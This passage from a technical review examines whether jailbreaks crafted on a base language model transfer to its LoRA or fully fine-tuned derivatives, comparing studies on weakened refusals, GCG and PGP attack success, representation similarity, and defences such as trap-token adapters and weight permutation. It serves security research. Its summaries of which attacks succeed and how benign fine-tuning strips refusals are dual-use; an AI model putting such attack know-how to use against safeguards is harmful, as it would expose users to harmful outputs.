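If fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, TSR can greatly overstate how much vulnerability the derivative has inherited. Suppose a share p of the crafted prompts work on the base, and the derivative answers a share q of harmful requests regardless of phrasing. If the two are unrelated, weakened refusals alone produce a TSR of about p × q, or 47% when p is 94.5% and q is 50%. If the derivative answers every harmful request, TSR equals p, just as it would with perfect transfer.

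Fine-tuning on harmless examples can remove most of a chat model's refusals of harmful requests. *Skin-Deep* (2026) reports how often seven chat models complied with such requests before and after LoRA training on harmless examples. Before training, five of the models complied with at most 4% of the requests. After training on 25 examples, all seven complied with at least 96%. The study uses more than one judge, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Testing whether attacks transfer to derivatives like these would be almost meaningless, because the models already comply with nearly all the harmful requests.

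Other results are less extreme. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that LoRA training on GSM8K, one of the five datasets in the transfer experiments, substantially weakened the safety of two models, though less than harmful data did. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), LoRA training on harmless data instead raised the refusal rate of a small Llama model from 82% to 95%.

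The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning may affect refusals too. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) tested both on Llama-3.1-8B, using harmless data designed to weaken refusals. The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The model's ASR was 84.6% after LoRA and 63.3% after full fine-tuning. For one competing method, the rates were 64.0% with LoRA and 23.7% with full fine-tuning, and for another they were 10.0% and 3.7%.

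These figures measure weakened refusals, not transfer from the base, and they come from deliberate attempts to cause harm. But they suggest another reason why a LoRA derivative might look more exposed, which is that LoRA may do more damage to refusals. A researcher who saw transferred prompts succeed more often on LoRA models could then wrongly conclude that LoRA had preserved more of the base's weaknesses.

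The same study shows that a developer can cause this by accident. The researchers used DPO to stop Llama-3.1-8B from refusing harmless requests. Its refusal rate on those requests fell from 8.8% to 0.4%, but the attack success rate on harmful requests rose from 11.3% to 87.3%.

### How much the training data matter

Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, kept the fine-tuning method fixed and varied the data. They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using Alpaca, three small specialist datasets and two harmful ones. They tested each model with GCG and two other gradient-based attacks, AutoPrompt and PEZ. For comparison, they sent the models 400 HarmBench requests with no attack. The table gives success rates in percent.

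| Training data | Average of three attacks | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.8 | 17.0 |
| Alpaca | 20.4 | 17.5 |
| Engineering | 20.0 | 17.0 |
| Legal | 21.7 | 17.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7 | 17.8 |
| Harmful, first set | 42.5 | 57.0 |
| Harmful, second set | 61.7 | 62.3 |

The harmless datasets made little difference. There is only weak evidence for Pandey and colleagues' conclusion that legal and cybersecurity data made the model more vulnerable. The attacks covered only about 80 requests each, so an increase of 2.9 points amounts to seven more successes in about 240 tests. Results were similar on Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon-7B, where no harmless dataset raised ASR by more than 1.2 points with PEZ, the only attack tried on them.

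The harmful datasets show why the control without an attack is important. After training on the second set, the attacks succeeded more than three times as often as on the original model, but the model also answered 62.3% of the requests with no attack, so the crafted prompts apparently added nothing. After training on the first set, the attacks did worse than plain requests, although the comparison isn't exact because the two tests used different numbers of requests.

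The attacks barely beat plain requests on the original model either, succeeding 18.8% of the time compared with 17.0%, so they were too weak to reveal much about inherited weaknesses. Pandey and colleagues also set out to measure how vulnerable each derivative was, not to test whether prompts found on the original model carried over. Their experiment does show that an adapter's rank is a very poor guide to how often a model refuses. All six adapters had the same rank and learning rate, but the success rate without an attack ranged from 17.0% to 62.3%.

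The amount of data doesn't explain why some harmless training destroys refusals and some hardly affects them. Training on Alpaca's 52,002 examples raised the rate without an attack by half a point, whereas 25 examples were enough to destroy refusals in *Skin-Deep*. The content of the examples, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data are more likely reasons. Pandey and colleagues also stopped each run once the training loss fell to a set level, which may have limited the damage.

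### Whether weakened refusals explain the transfer results

Tan and colleagues ran the control, sending unaltered AdvBench requests to all the base models and their fine-tuned derivatives. Success rates were near zero throughout, and exactly zero for both Llama 2 models and their derivatives. This means q in the formula above is close to zero, so a general collapse of refusals can't account for TSRs of 60% to 90%.

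A derivative could refuse every plain request and still comply with crafted prompts more often than its base does. White-box attacks test for this, and their success rates differed little between bases and derivatives. On average, GCG succeeded on 48.0% of requests on the bases and 49.8% on the derivatives, and AutoDAN on 59.5% and 60.3%. The largest GCG increase for any one base was 5.6 points, on Llama-2-13B. Fine-tuning therefore made the derivatives at most slightly easier to attack, so inheritance better explains most of the successes.

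This reassurance applies to the 40 fully fine-tuned models. The results for plain requests don't cover the LoRA and RLHF versions separately. Since LoRA's TSR was only 1.9 points higher, the whole gap could arise because the LoRA models refuse slightly less often.

### Whether the base has to match

GCG prompts work better on derivatives of their own base than on derivatives of other bases. In one comparison attack, Tan and colleagues used GCG to craft prompts that work on both Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, a chat model that also descends from Llama 2. The average TSR was 40.2% on derivatives of Llama-2-7B but only 0.6% on derivatives of Llama-2-13B, and the averages for the other six bases ranged from 1.4% to 21.8%. Both Llama models come from the same developer and had the same kinds of safety training, so similar training was evidently not enough for these prompts to transfer.

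*Misrouter* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a different kind of language model, the mixture of experts. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts, and the attack exploits the router's choices. Prompts crafted on a public base transferred better to its fine-tuned versions than to unrelated models. The paper attributes this to the derivatives keeping the base's layers and experts, so that a prompt is likely to take much the same route through them.

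Tan and colleagues found an exception to this pattern: prompts found on Qwen-7B with PGP worked better on a derivative of DeepSeek-7B than on Qwen's own. This probably has more to do with how easily DeepSeek's derivatives are jailbroken than with any similarity between the two models. DeepSeek's derivatives had the highest average TSR under PGP, and white-box AutoDAN succeeded on them every time. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found a comparable asymmetry with strings added to the end of a request. Strings optimised on Llama 3.2, which resists jailbreaks fairly well, transferred better to the less resistant Qwen than strings optimised on Qwen did to Llama.

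Some attacks, such as translating requests into other languages, don't need the base model. Translation had an average TSR of 17.1% over the eight families, not far below GCG's 21.9%. On derivatives of Llama-2-13B, translation did much better than GCG, with a TSR of 25.4% against 9.4%.

Given these results, a developer can expect only limited protection from fine-tuning that just moves a derivative away from its base. PGP's TSR was often above 60% when the prompts were crafted on a different base, and averaged 75% when they were crafted on the derivative's own base. Removing everything specific to the shared weights might therefore, in many cases, lower the attacker's success by only about 15 points. The benefit could be larger against an attack like GCG, whose prompts depend more on the particular model, or when the attacker's alternative base is a poor source of transferable prompts. For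 example, prompts crafted on Llama-2-13B had an average TSR of only about 37% on derivatives of other bases.

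## Training steps, learning rate and distance from the base

A developer controls the amount of fine-tuning mainly through the number of training steps and the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. If inherited attacks fail because the derivative has moved away from the base, more steps or a higher learning rate should make more of them fail. Testing this requires knowing how far a given number of steps and learning rate move the model, which differs between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

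### Where LoRA and full fine-tuning change a model

Kazakov, Javat and Cakir (2026), in *How Does SAM-3 Adapt?*, compared the deltas from LoRA and full fine-tuning in SAM-3, a large model that outlines objects that a user marks with a box or names. They fine-tuned it on five datasets of medical scans, satellite images and photographs of materials. LoRA at rank 8 trained about 0.5% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, yet its outlines were slightly more accurate on four of the five datasets. The largest gap was on the photographs of materials, where LoRA scored 0.716 and full fine-tuning scored 0.680 (a score of 1 means perfect overlap with the correct outline).

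They then added up the squared changes to the attention matrices that the adapters could modify and found which part of the model accounted for most of the total.

| Dataset | Method | Part that changed most | Share of squared change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon scans | Full fine-tuning | Mask decoder | 95.0 |
| Colon scans | LoRA | Vision backbone | 98.3 |
| Satellite images | Full fine-tuning | Object detector | 77.2 |
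| Satellite images | LoRA | Vision backbone | 62.0 |

LoRA mostly changed the vision backbone, which turns the image into features, while full fine-tuning mostly changed the later parts, which use those features to find objects and draw outlines. The learning rates may explain much of this difference. LoRA used the same rate throughout the model, whereas full fine-tuning used lower rates for the pretrained encoders than for the rest.

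Where fine-tuning changes the weights matters for transfer because many attacks on images corrupt the backbone's features. If full fine-tuning leaves the backbone almost unchanged, an attack should corrupt the features that reach the decoder nearly as much as if the developer had frozen the backbone. On the colon scans, full fine-tuning could therefore leave a derivative more exposed to such an attack than LoRA does, contrary to the usual expectation.

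That depends on the sizes of the two deltas, which Kazakov and colleagues don't report. On the colon scans, the adapters could reach only the backbone and the decoder. The backbone accounted for about 5% of the squared change under full fine-tuning and 98% under LoRA, but it would still have changed more under full fine-tuning if the full delta had more than about 4.4 times the norm of LoRA's. They also ran no attacks, so their results show only that two derivatives can do a task equally well after changing in different places.

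The full fine-tuning updates were close to low-rank, with a small number of directions accounting for a large part of the change. On the colon scans, Kazakov and colleagues kept only the largest directions of the full update to the attention matrices. Accuracy improved as they kept more directions but stayed below that of the original fine-tuned model. The adapters changed the weights in different directions from full fine-tuning. These results undercut the idea that full fine-tuning must disrupt an attack more because its update has a higher rank.

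Larger adapters were not reliably more accurate. LoRA's accuracy on the colon scans was almost the same at every rank from 1 upwards. On that dataset, HiRA, another adapter method, trained 64 times as many parameters as LoRA and was less accurate.

### How far a training recipe moves the weights

Most developers train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient so that one step usually moves the weight by at most about the learning rate, η. After T steps at a constant learning rate, a weight has moved by about ηT if every step was in the same direction, and by about η√T if the steps were in random directions.

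Tan and colleagues trained their fully fine-tuned derivatives at a learning rate of 0.00001 with 16 examples per step, so one pass through the 8,000 mathematics problems of GSM8K takes 500 steps. Over those steps, Adam would have moved a typical weight by about 0.0002 if the steps went in random directions, or by about 0.005 if they all went in the same direction. A matrix with 4,096 columns keeps its outputs about as large as its inputs when its entries are about 0.016 in size. The weight distance could therefore be anywhere from about 1% to about 30% of the weights' original size.

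The training recipe alone therefore doesn't predict distance well. Raising the learning rate tenfold raises both estimates of distance tenfold, at least until training becomes unstable. Taking ten times as many steps multiplies the distance by about 3 to 10, depending on how consistently the steps point in one direction. A schedule that lowers the learning rate during training reduces the effect of the later steps.

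At the same learning rate, LoRA moves the weights much less than full fine-tuning does, at least early on. Its matrix B starts at zero, and after some training its entries have a small typical size b. If the entries of A are about 0.01 in size and have random signs, each entry of the update BA at rank 8 is the sum of eight products of about 0.01b, which typically comes to about 0.03b. Full fine-tuning would have moved each weight by about b, some 35 times as far. The constant that multiplies BA can narrow the gap, as can growth in A later in training.

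If Tan and colleagues used one learning rate for both methods, their full deltas were probably many times larger than their LoRA deltas, yet gave almost no extra protection. The LoRA derivatives should then have been very close to their bases, so it is odd that nearly one in five prompts that worked on the base failed on them. Either the adapters moved further than this estimate suggests, or many of those prompts barely worked on the base. Publishing the norms of the deltas would show which explanation is right.

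### Longer training and higher learning rates in language models

In Tan and colleagues' main experiments, PGP's average TSR hardly varied with the size of the fine-tuning dataset, but the datasets also differed in subject. CodeEvol and CodeAlpaca both contain programming tasks, and CodeAlpaca is more than four times as large, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of the amount of training.

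On derivatives of the eight main bases, the average TSRs for the two datasets were within half a point of each other. The researchers also tested three smaller bases and two with 70 billion weights (which they fine-tuned with LoRA). Across all thirteen bases, TSR was higher after the longer training on eight, lower on four and equal on one. The gap between the two datasets ranged from −11 to +12 points on individual bases, so other differences between the datasets, or chance, had more influence than the number of steps.

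PGP's prompts may be too robust to show an effect. GCG's prompts are more fragile. In an earlier version of their paper, Tan and colleagues counted how many of 250 GCG prompts worked on the derivatives of four bases. The table gives these counts, with the approximate number of training steps in brackets.

| Base | On the base itself | GSM8K (500) | Dolly (940) | CodeEvol (1,100) | Alpaca (1,250) | CodeAlpaca (5,000) |
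|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 88 | 77 | 68 | 73 | 75 | 78 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96 | 53 | 38 | 77 | 51 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 107 | 86 | 83 | 109 | 92 | 114 |
| Gemma-7B | 100 | 39 | 79 | 41 | 75 | 51 |

More prompts worked after 5,000 steps than after 500 on every base. Between the two programming datasets, the number of working prompts rose on three bases and fell on Llama-3-8B. So even with the fragile prompts, more training showed no sign of reducing transfer over this range.

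The content of the data seems to matter more, though its effect depends on the base. The derivatives of Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-7B were most vulnerable after training on programming tasks. For Gemma-7B, nearly twice as many prompts still worked after training on general instructions as after training on mathematics or programming.

These counts are not quite transfer rates, because they must include some prompts that failed on the base. On the CodeAlpaca derivative of DeepSeek-7B, 114 prompts worked, but only 107 had worked on the base.

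Tan and colleagues also varied the learning rate and the number of passes over the training data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the same Alpaca data each time, with the same optimiser, batch size and random seed. They describe PGP's TSR as largely stable, with no setting that consistently helped or hindered the attack.

Among the studies discussed here, this is the most direct test of how the amount of fine-tuning affects transfer in a language model. However, the paper tests only ordinary variations in training, and for these runs it reports only TSR, not how far the weights moved or how well each model did its task. The result is useful to a developer who wonders whether another pass over the data or a somewhat higher learning rate would stop inherited jailbreaks, but it is much less informative about derivatives that have moved far from the base model.

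A range of training steps or learning rates is wide enough to test the effect of distance from the base if either transfer or task performance clearly falls within it. If transfer falls first, the developer has found an amount of fine-tuning that gives some protection with little loss of performance. If the model stops being useful first, the amount that would block the attack has no practical value. If neither falls, the effect of larger distances remains unknown.

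The test could also have missed a small decline. With 100 prompts and a TSR near 69%, each result has a standard error of about 4.6 points, although using the same requests throughout makes comparisons somewhat more precise. Changing only the format of the training examples, from Alpaca to Dolly, raised TSR from 69% to 73%. A five-point effect from longer training would be hard to distinguish from such variation.

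Two other results from the same base are consistent with fairly stable transfer. Fine-tuning on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, gave a TSR of 65%, close to the 66% to 78% on the other five datasets. Tan and colleagues also crafted prompts on one derivative, tried them on other derivatives of the same base, and report moderate but consistent success. If two derivatives have perpendicular deltas of equal length, they are about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the base, so some jailbreaks probably transfer across a greater distance than that between a base and its derivative.

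### Robustness during an image model's training

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) took much more frequent measurements during training, but of a different quantity and in image models. It fine-tuned a vision transformer, pretrained on 14 million images, on five datasets using seven methods, including LoRA, full fine-tuning and training only a new head. It attacked the models repeatedly during training, every 50 steps for the first 700 steps, because a model can learn a new classification task within a few passes over the data.

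On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, four of the methods (LoRA, full fine-tuning, a standard adapter and training only the biases) reached about 90% accuracy within 1,000 steps. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25% at around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. The early rise probably reflects the model learning the task rather than becoming more resistant, because the new output layer starts with random weights and the model at first gets few images right even without an attack.

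During the later fall in robustness, the model's ordinary accuracy held up. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning first uses the features the base already has, then picks up fragile patterns in the new data that improve accuracy but that an attacker can easily disrupt. Robustness declined slightly more gradually with LoRA and the adapter than with full fine-tuning or bias training.

Li and colleagues crafted every attack on the fine-tuned model itself, using its current weights, so they measured white-box robustness, and this result does not show that transfer rises. They leave attacks without access to the weights for future work.

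To first order, the effect of a transfer attack is the white-box effect multiplied by the gradient alignment. Suppose training makes the gradient 1.5 times as long and reduces the alignment from 0.9 to 0.6. The white-box attack becomes 50% more effective, but the transfer attack is as effective as before, since 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If the alignment fell below 0.6, the transfer attack would become less effective even though the model had become more fragile.

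Their explanation also suggests that a derivative's vulnerability to white-box attacks could change without a matching change in its vulnerability to transfer attacks. If the fragile patterns come from the new data, the base doesn't have them, so an attacker working on the base can't target them. White-box attacks would then exploit weaknesses the derivative acquired during fine-tuning, while transfer attacks would depend on those it inherited.

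These results are still relevant to the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Li and colleagues scored each method by the combinations of accuracy and robustness it achieved during training, with a higher score for a better balance. LoRA scored higher than full fine-tuning on four of the five datasets (such as 0.14 against 0.11 on CIFAR-10) and lower on Caltech256 (0.23 against 0.26). LoRA derivatives were therefore not generally more fragile. If they are more exposed to attacks from the base, as the image studies of transfer suggest, the more likely reason is that they stay better aligned with it. The researchers tuned the training settings for each dataset, so different methods may move a model different distances from the base in the same number of steps. They also limited pixel changes to a very small amount, 1 on a scale of 0 to 255.

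Li and colleagues also argue mathematically that updating more weights makes a model more vulnerable, but their derivation wrongly treats the old and new contributions from the same input as if they were independent. The base in their example is a linear classifier with d weights, each equal to 1/d, and fine-tuning adds another 1/d to k of them. They conclude that full fine-tuning, with k = d, allows the classifier to reach the same accuracy with weaker features. But that update doubles every weight, which doubles the score without changing its sign, so the derivative makes exactly the same predictions as the base.

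In the corrected example, the delta is as large as the base, a weight distance of 100%, yet every attack that works on the base also works on the derivative.

### Similarity of representations

Since a large change in the weights can leave a model's behaviour unchanged, it may be better to measure how differently two models represent their inputs. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, did this for 20 open language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 0.5 and 70 billion weights. (Theirs is an earlier version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*.)

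Their measure works as follows. They give a model 10,000 harmless prompts and record the hidden state at the last token, about 80% of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they list the 100 other prompts whose hidden states are nearest. They do the same with a second model and compare the lists:

similarity = neighbours on both lists ÷ neighbours on either list

If the models share 59 of 100 neighbours on average, the similarity is 59 ÷ 141, or 0.42. Identical models score 1. Rotating the hidden states or scaling them all by the same factor doesn't change the score, so the doubled linear classifier would correctly score 1 against the base.

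Angell and colleagues applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, giving 10,329 prompts, and took ten answers to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. They define a prompt's strength as the average of its ten scores, and count the prompt as a success on another model if at least one of that model's ten answers scores 0.5 or higher.

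A prompt's strength on one model tended to predict its success on another better when the two models were more similar. Prediction was also good for some dissimilar pairs, but it was not poor for any highly similar pair. The relationship between similarity and prediction quality was tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights.

The plot shows the quality of the predictions against similarity, not the share of prompts that transfer. The score, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that fails. It could be close to perfect even if only 1% of prompts succeeded on the target, as long as those were the strongest on the source. So the plot supports a link between similarity and shared weaknesses, but it doesn't give a derivative's transfer rate.

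### Making models more alike

In a second experiment, Angell and colleagues tested whether raising similarity increases transfer. They trained a student model to imitate a teacher from another family, using the teacher's answers to about 52,000 harmless instructions. They added 5,120 of the student's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests, and used no harmful answers from the teacher.

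With Gemma-2-27B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. In two other pairs it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. In all three pairs, most of the rise came early, and similarity levelled off well before the end of one pass over the data.

Prompts that were strong on the student also did better against the teacher as training went on. Angell and colleagues then used GCG to craft new prompts on each student before and after imitation training, and the prompts crafted after training always transferred better.

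The rise in transfer for the known prompts could also come from a change in which prompts were counted. At each stage, the researchers averaged over only the prompts that were then strong on the student. If the student became harder to jailbreak, for instance because of the added refusals, only the most powerful prompts would remain, and those would probably do better against any target. Trying the same prompts on an unrelated model would test for this. A student trained to imitate a different teacher would also be a good control.

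This experiment tracks transfer over the course of training, but it moves the source of the attack towards a fixed target, whereas fine-tuning a derivative moves the target away from a fixed source. The amounts of training can still be compared. The students had about 1,800 updates at a learning rate of 0.00001. Tan and colleagues used the same rate, and a range of step counts that easily includes 1,800, for derivatives that mostly remained vulnerable. The same modest amount of training can therefore make a model noticeably more like another one without stopping attacks on its base from transferring to it, because a student can become more like its teacher while staying close to the model it started from.

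### Similarity or weight distance

Feature similarity to the base is probably a better predictor of transfer than weight distance. Fine-tuning can change the weights a lot without changing the features the model computes from its inputs, as in the doubling example, and a small weight change in a sensitive direction can change those features a lot. The experiments in *Renofeation* support this, since keeping a derivative's features close to the base's preserved the attack more reliably than keeping its weights close.

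But this measure of similarity can miss changes in how a model responds to jailbreaks, because Angell and colleagues used harmless prompts to keep refusals from affecting the result. A developer could train a derivative to refuse jailbreaks while barely changing which harmless prompts it treats as alike. Transfer would then fall while similarity stayed high. The measure also uses only one layer, which Angell and colleagues suggest is why transfer doesn't follow similarity more closely during imitation training.

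Similarities above 0.5 were also rare among the 20 models, and a lightly fine-tuned derivative would probably score well above that against its own base. The data therefore provide little evidence about whether a drop from, say, 0.95 to 0.85 matters for transfer.

Weight distance is easier to calculate because it needs no prompts or choice of layer. It can also show which layers changed. Both measures require access to the derivative's internals, which its developer has. An attacker without that access could only make a rough estimate, using a stand-in made from the same base.

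### The curve that is still missing

None of these studies measured how transfer from a fixed base changes as one derivative moves further away, which would show how the amount of fine-tuning affects transfer. Tan and colleagues varied the training but don't give the distances from the base for those runs. Li and colleagues tracked training closely but measured white-box robustness, not transfer. Angell and colleagues measured similarity and transfer during training, but the source model was the one changing. *Renofeation* compared attack success with weight distance, but across derivatives that also differed in training method and dataset.

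A good experiment would separate size from the other differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning. It could go like this:

1. Choose one base and one dataset, and craft a fixed set of attacks on the base. Include weak and strong attacks, and record how comfortably each one succeeds there.
2. Fine-tune the base with LoRA and in full, using several learning rates for each, and save the model at many points during training.
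3. At each point, measure the norm of the delta in every layer, the similarity to the base, task accuracy and the success of the fixed attacks. For LoRA, the delta is the product BA, including its multiplying constant, not the two thin matrices separately.
4. Compare LoRA and full derivatives that have the same norm and the same task accuracy.

The fourth step may be impossible for some tasks, because LoRA might always reach a given accuracy with a smaller delta. In that case, attacks would survive LoRA in practice because LoRA changes the model less, and the shape of its updates need not be part of the explanation.

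Where LoRA and full derivatives can be matched for distance from the base, equal exposure would mean that the size of the update is enough to explain any difference between the methods in ordinary use. If the LoRA derivatives were more exposed, LoRA's low rank or the location of its changes would have to matter. Keeping only the eight largest directions of each full update, then scaling the result back up to the update's original norm, could isolate the effect of rank. Restricting full fine-tuning to the matrices that LoRA adapts would help isolate the effect of location.

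Random deltas with the same norm in each layer as the trained delta would show how much of the loss in transfer comes from distance alone. If attacks survived a random change but not a trained one of the same size, the direction of the trained change would be responsible for the loss. Researchers could also multiply a finished delta by factors between 0 and 2 and add each result to the base, to measure transfer at different distances in one direction without more training. Task accuracy would change with the factor, so this test would complement the matched comparison but couldn't replace it.

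The usual controls would need repeating on every saved model, since long training can weaken refusals or, as in the image models, make the derivative easier to attack directly. The white-box attack would take the most compute of these controls. The comparison would also need far more than 100 prompts. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between transfer rates of 70% and 75% would require about 1,250 independent prompts per method. Using the same prompts on both derivatives would reduce that number, but each method would still need several training runs to show that the difference comes from the method and not from chance variation between runs.

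## Updates whose size does not predict transfer

Until someone runs that experiment, extreme cases are the best test of whether size matters. They show that size alone doesn't decide whether attacks transfer, since some small adapters protect a derivative and some large changes to the weights leave it exposed.

### A small adapter that stops transfer

In *TrapSuffix* (another version is titled *Snare*), Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters to resist jailbreaks that append an optimised string of tokens, or suffix, to a harmful request. The adapters have rank 8 and modify only the query and value matrices, as in the ordinary LoRA derivatives that Tan and colleagues tested. Du and colleagues give the adapters' average size as 15.87 MB, although the three sizes they list average 24.2 MB. The models themselves are at least 15,000 MB.

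The transfer test applied suffixes optimised on each base model to the same model with its adapter. The table also includes the attack's success rate on the unprotected base model in the main test.

| Model | Adapter size (MB) | Parameters trained (%) | Success on the base (%) | Success of base suffixes on the adapted model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 9.64 | 0.033 | 89 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.02 | 0.042 | 38 | 0 |
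| Vicuna-13B | 50.04 | 0.101 | 81 | 0 |

Tan and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on two of these bases. After ordinary full fine-tuning, the attack's average TSR was 29.4% for Llama-3-8B and 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. The two studies used different requests, judges and attack settings, so the numbers aren't closely comparable. But full fine-tuning trained more than 2,000 times as many parameters as these adapters did, and a good share of the attacks still worked.

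The zero success rates depend on an unusual definition of success. Du and colleagues train rare "trap" tokens into the model that an attacker's search should drift towards, and they count a jailbreak containing any of them as a failure because the developer can trace it. When they optimised suffixes directly on the adapted models, the same attack produced 91 jailbreaks, but all were traceable, so the reported success rate was zero. If the test covered 100 requests per model, as seems likely from their other figures, the rate including traceable jailbreaks was about 30%, compared with 69% on the base models.

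This probably doesn't explain the zeros in the transfer test. In a separate test on other companies' models, Du and colleagues classed the suffixes from the unprotected bases as untraceable, so the definition would not have hidden any successes by those suffixes. The adapters therefore seem to have made the models harder to attack and changed the remaining weaknesses so that the base's suffixes don't exploit them.

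The training objective gives a good reason to expect this. Let r be the loss on a harmful answer when the request ends with a random suffix, and t the loss when the suffix contains a trap token. (A higher loss means that the model is less likely to give the answer.) Two of the penalties that training tries to reduce are

max(0, t − r + 0.42) + (2 − t)

Training makes harmful answers less likely after a strange string of tokens, although Du and colleagues present the first penalty as a way of making trap suffixes look attractive to an attacker. When that penalty is above zero, the t terms cancel and the sum is 2.42 − r, which training can reduce only by raising r. When it is zero, training raises t instead. Another penalty favours a harmless reply over the harmful one. The update therefore points against suffix attacks in general, much like the update in the linear example that had the opposite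 sign to every weight.

The adapters also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only 0.7 points for Llama, 1.5 for Qwen and 4.2 for Vicuna, so damage to the models doesn't explain why the attacks failed.

But the result may not extend to new requests. Du and colleagues took both their training and test requests from JailbreakBench, a collection of 100 requests, and don't describe keeping the two sets separate. The adapters may have partly learned to resist those particular requests.

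They also include no adapter trained only on ordinary instructions. They did remove the trap penalties one or two at a time, and a GCG attack still failed on all 25 requests every time. But the attack had succeeded on only four of those requests before any training, so we can't tell from this experiment which part of the objective mattered. The best available control comes from Tan and colleagues, whose ordinary LoRA derivatives of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had TSRs of 79% and 82%, though under a stronger attack.

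Du and colleagues show that the number of trained parameters doesn't determine transfer. But they trained for 40 passes over the data and don't report how far the weights moved, so the distance may not have been small.

In some of the model families, suffixes optimised on the adapted model still had a limited effect on the base, but suffixes optimised on the base never worked on the adapted model. The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so distance alone can't explain this difference.

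### Shuffled pixels and a secret key

MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) described an earlier defence for image models in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*. They divided each image into square blocks and shuffled the pixel values within each block in an order set by a secret key. They then fine-tuned a vision transformer on the shuffled images, either in full or with rank-16 LoRA, which trained about 1.6% as many parameters.

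They tested each derivative on two sets of attacked images, in which each pixel value could change by at most 4 on the 0 to 255 scale. They made one set by attacking the pretrained model and the other by attacking a stand-in, which they fine-tuned in the same way but with a guessed key. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Fine-tuning | Block width (pixels) | No attack | Attack from the pretrained model | Attack from the stand-in |
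|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 | 83.4 | 78.8 | 81.5 |
| Full | 8 | 82.6 | 78.8 | 80.7 |
| Full | 16 | 82.0 | 78.7 | 79.6 |
| LoRA | 4 | 81.1 | 78.4 | 51.6 |
| LoRA | 8 | 79.9 | 78.7 | 7.6 |
| LoRA | 16 | 79.7 | 79.0 | 0.7 |

The attack cut the undefended model's accuracy from 85.1% to zero, but it lowered the accuracy of the LoRA derivatives by at most 2.7 points and that of the fully fine-tuned ones by only 3.3 to 4.6 points. An attacker who tried only the pretrained model would have concluded that LoRA protects a derivative at least as well as full fine-tuning.

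The weight changes only partly explain the reduced transfer, because the shuffle also scrambles the attacker's perturbation before it reaches the network. But the shuffle alone would not be enough to reduce transfer, because a change in the weights could cancel it. This transformer first multiplies the pixels of each 16 by 16 patch by a weight matrix. Reordering the matrix's columns to match the shuffle would cancel it exactly, and the derivative would then respond to every image, attacked or not, just as the pretrained model does. Full fine-tuning could in principle have learned this reordering, but the results show that it didn't. A rank-16 adapter generally can't, because reordering hundreds of columns is a change of much higher rank.

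The stand-in results are harder to explain. With the largest blocks, two LoRA models with different keys shared nearly all the weaknesses the attack exploited, while the pretrained model shared almost none of them. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that the adapter on the first layer didn't fully capture the shuffle. If so, the LoRA models may have learned similar ways of handling shuffled images regardless of the key. The two LoRA models' weights may also have been closer to each other than to the pretrained model's, but the paper doesn't report those distances. Either way, a small update trained for an unusual purpose stopped attacks from the base model but not from another model trained for the same purpose.

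### Large changes that leave every attack intact

The opposite counterexample needs no experiment. Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden units, which compute intermediate values that the network then combines into a score:

score = 3 × max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂)

The first unit has input weights 2 and −1 and output weight 3. The second has input weights 1 and 1 and output weight −1. If the two units swap places, each keeping its input and output weights, the network adds the same two terms in the other order, so the score is the same for every input.

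The weights, however, have changed a lot. Listed in order, they were (2, −1, 3, 1, 1, −1) and are now (1, 1, −1, 2, −1, 3). The distance between the two lists is √42 and the length of the original is √17, so the weight distance is √42/√17, or 157%.

An attack that moves the input from (1, 1) to (0.8, 1.2) lowers the original network's score from 1 to −0.8 and changes the class. The swapped network gives exactly the same scores, so this attack transfers perfectly, as would any other.

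The same holds for a layer with thousands of hidden units. If the units' weights are unrelated, randomly reordering the units typically gives a weight distance of about 141%. Replacing the layer with an unrelated one of the same norm would give about the same distance but probably stop many attacks.

Ordinary fine-tuning starts with the units in the base model's order and rarely changes the weights enough to rearrange them, so this problem shouldn't often distort comparisons between a base and its derivatives. A developer who reorders the units on purpose can avoid the problem by restoring the original order before subtracting the base's weights.

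### When training follows the rearrangement

Tan and colleagues use this kind of rearrangement as a defence, which they call PGP-Guard. Before fine-tuning, the developer applies two secret changes to the base. One reorders the hidden units in each MLP block, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. The other rescales the attention weights in pairs, so that the factors cancel:

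Q′ = QA, K′ = KA⁻¹, V′ = VB, W′ = B⁻¹W

Q, K and V are an attention head's queries, keys and values; W is its output matrix; and A and B are diagonal matrices of random factors. The developer then fine-tunes as usual.

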